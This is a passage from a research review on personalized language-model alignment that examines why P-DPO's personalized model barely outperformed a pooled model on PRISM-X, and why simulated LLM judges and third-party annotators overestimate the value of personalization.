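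These results cast doubt on earlier evidence for P-DPO. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate 20 PRISM participants and compare answers from the personalized and pooled models. The personalized versions won 62% to 66% of the time, far above the 51% among real people. Part of the gap arises because ties counted as wins for both sides, and the models and prompts also differed. Still, a simulated judge can evidently rate a personalized model much higher than its users would.

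The same caution applies to other studies in which a language model stands in for a described person, including PReF's experiment on PRISM and the test in which GPT-5.1 judged Variational Reward Factorization's picks. GPT-4o is now old, and newer or specially trained simulators may do better, but researchers need to check them against individual people rather than averages. The findings don't apply directly to simulated users based on formulas or reward models, as in PersonalLLM, because those users aren't meant to imitate particular people. It is still unknown whether real people disagree in similar ways to those users.

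### Raters who judge for someone else

Using human judges does not solve the problem if they are not the users. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used a language model to infer facts about each user from real chatbot conversations, such as being a Java developer. Three paid annotators decided which facts were relevant to a new question. Five language models then answered with and without those facts, and the annotators compared the two answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

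The annotators rated the personalized answer no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. Their average rating was 3.18, while language models rating the same answers averaged 3.41 to 4.02. Several of these models gave higher ratings to answers that openly mentioned a personal fact, as in "Given your interest in machine learning," but such mentions made no difference to the annotators.

Zhang and colleagues also trained small reward models to predict the human ratings. The models' predictions correlated with those ratings at only about 0.3, similar to the better language-model judges. The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325, which limits what any model could achieve, but the limit is well above 0.3. If each rating is a shared opinion plus independent noise, a perfect predictor of the shared opinion would correlate at about 0.77 with the average of the three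 annotators' ratings.

The shortfall is probably due in part to the small dataset, which has only 1,101 ratings of 80 pairs of answers. The annotators may also have disagreed about what a stranger would want, and a single score cannot represent that disagreement. These were not personalized reward models that learn from a user's own choices, so the result mainly shows how hard it is to judge what suits another person.

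### Why the individual gain was so small

People's inconsistency does not explain why the personalized model's win rate in *PRISM-X* was only 51%. Participants' rankings and ratings agreed on 79% of pairs. If both are noisy reports of the same preference, with independent errors, each is right about 88% of the time. Correcting for these errors leaves the win rate at about 51% and raises the upper end of its confidence interval from 53% to 54%.

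A shortage of data is more plausible. PRISM contains about 46 ratings per person, but they come from only about five conversations, and many rate different answers to the same message. P-DPO has to estimate ten weights from these ratings. In the simulated Reddit test, where P-DPO worked well, each worker supplied about 2,300 comparisons. The simulated workers also disagreed as sharply as possible, so we can't tell whether the amount of data or the disagreement made the difference. With 50 to 150 comparisons from each real TL;DR worker, personalization still improved predictions by only one or two points in the better-controlled studies. This is partial evidence that more data alone may not help much.

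The participants may also have wanted mostly the same things from these answers. Kirk and colleagues had expected training on people from so many countries to dilute the benefit for each person, but the pooled model did nearly as well as the personalized one. Most people seem to have liked specific, longer and friendlier answers. Their tastes could still differ in general, since short replies from small language models may seldom differ in personal fit as sharply as the pairs Ma and colleagues built.

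Some differences in users' preferences may also be predictable from their prompts. If people who like blunt answers also write blunt messages, a pooled model can learn to answer them bluntly without knowing who they are. Returning participants who raised the same subjects as in 2023 would then get partly personalized answers even from the pooled model.

A weak method could also contribute. P-DPO represented 1,500 people as mixtures of only ten shared sets of tokens, and half of its loss did not depend on the user. In the simulated Reddit test, using two shared sets instead of five cut accuracy from 91% to 73%, so having too few sets can reduce accuracy. But Variational Reward Factorization and Meta Reward Modeling, which work quite differently, also made only small gains on PRISM. This suggests that the data limited the gains, because it had too few comparisons per person, too little disagreement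 in them, or both.

The personalized model's small lead may not have come from personalization, since the model also had extra parameters and a different loss. Researchers could test this by giving each participant the same P-DPO model twice, once with their own soft tokens and once with a stranger's. If people liked both equally, the lead would not have come from modeling their individual preferences.
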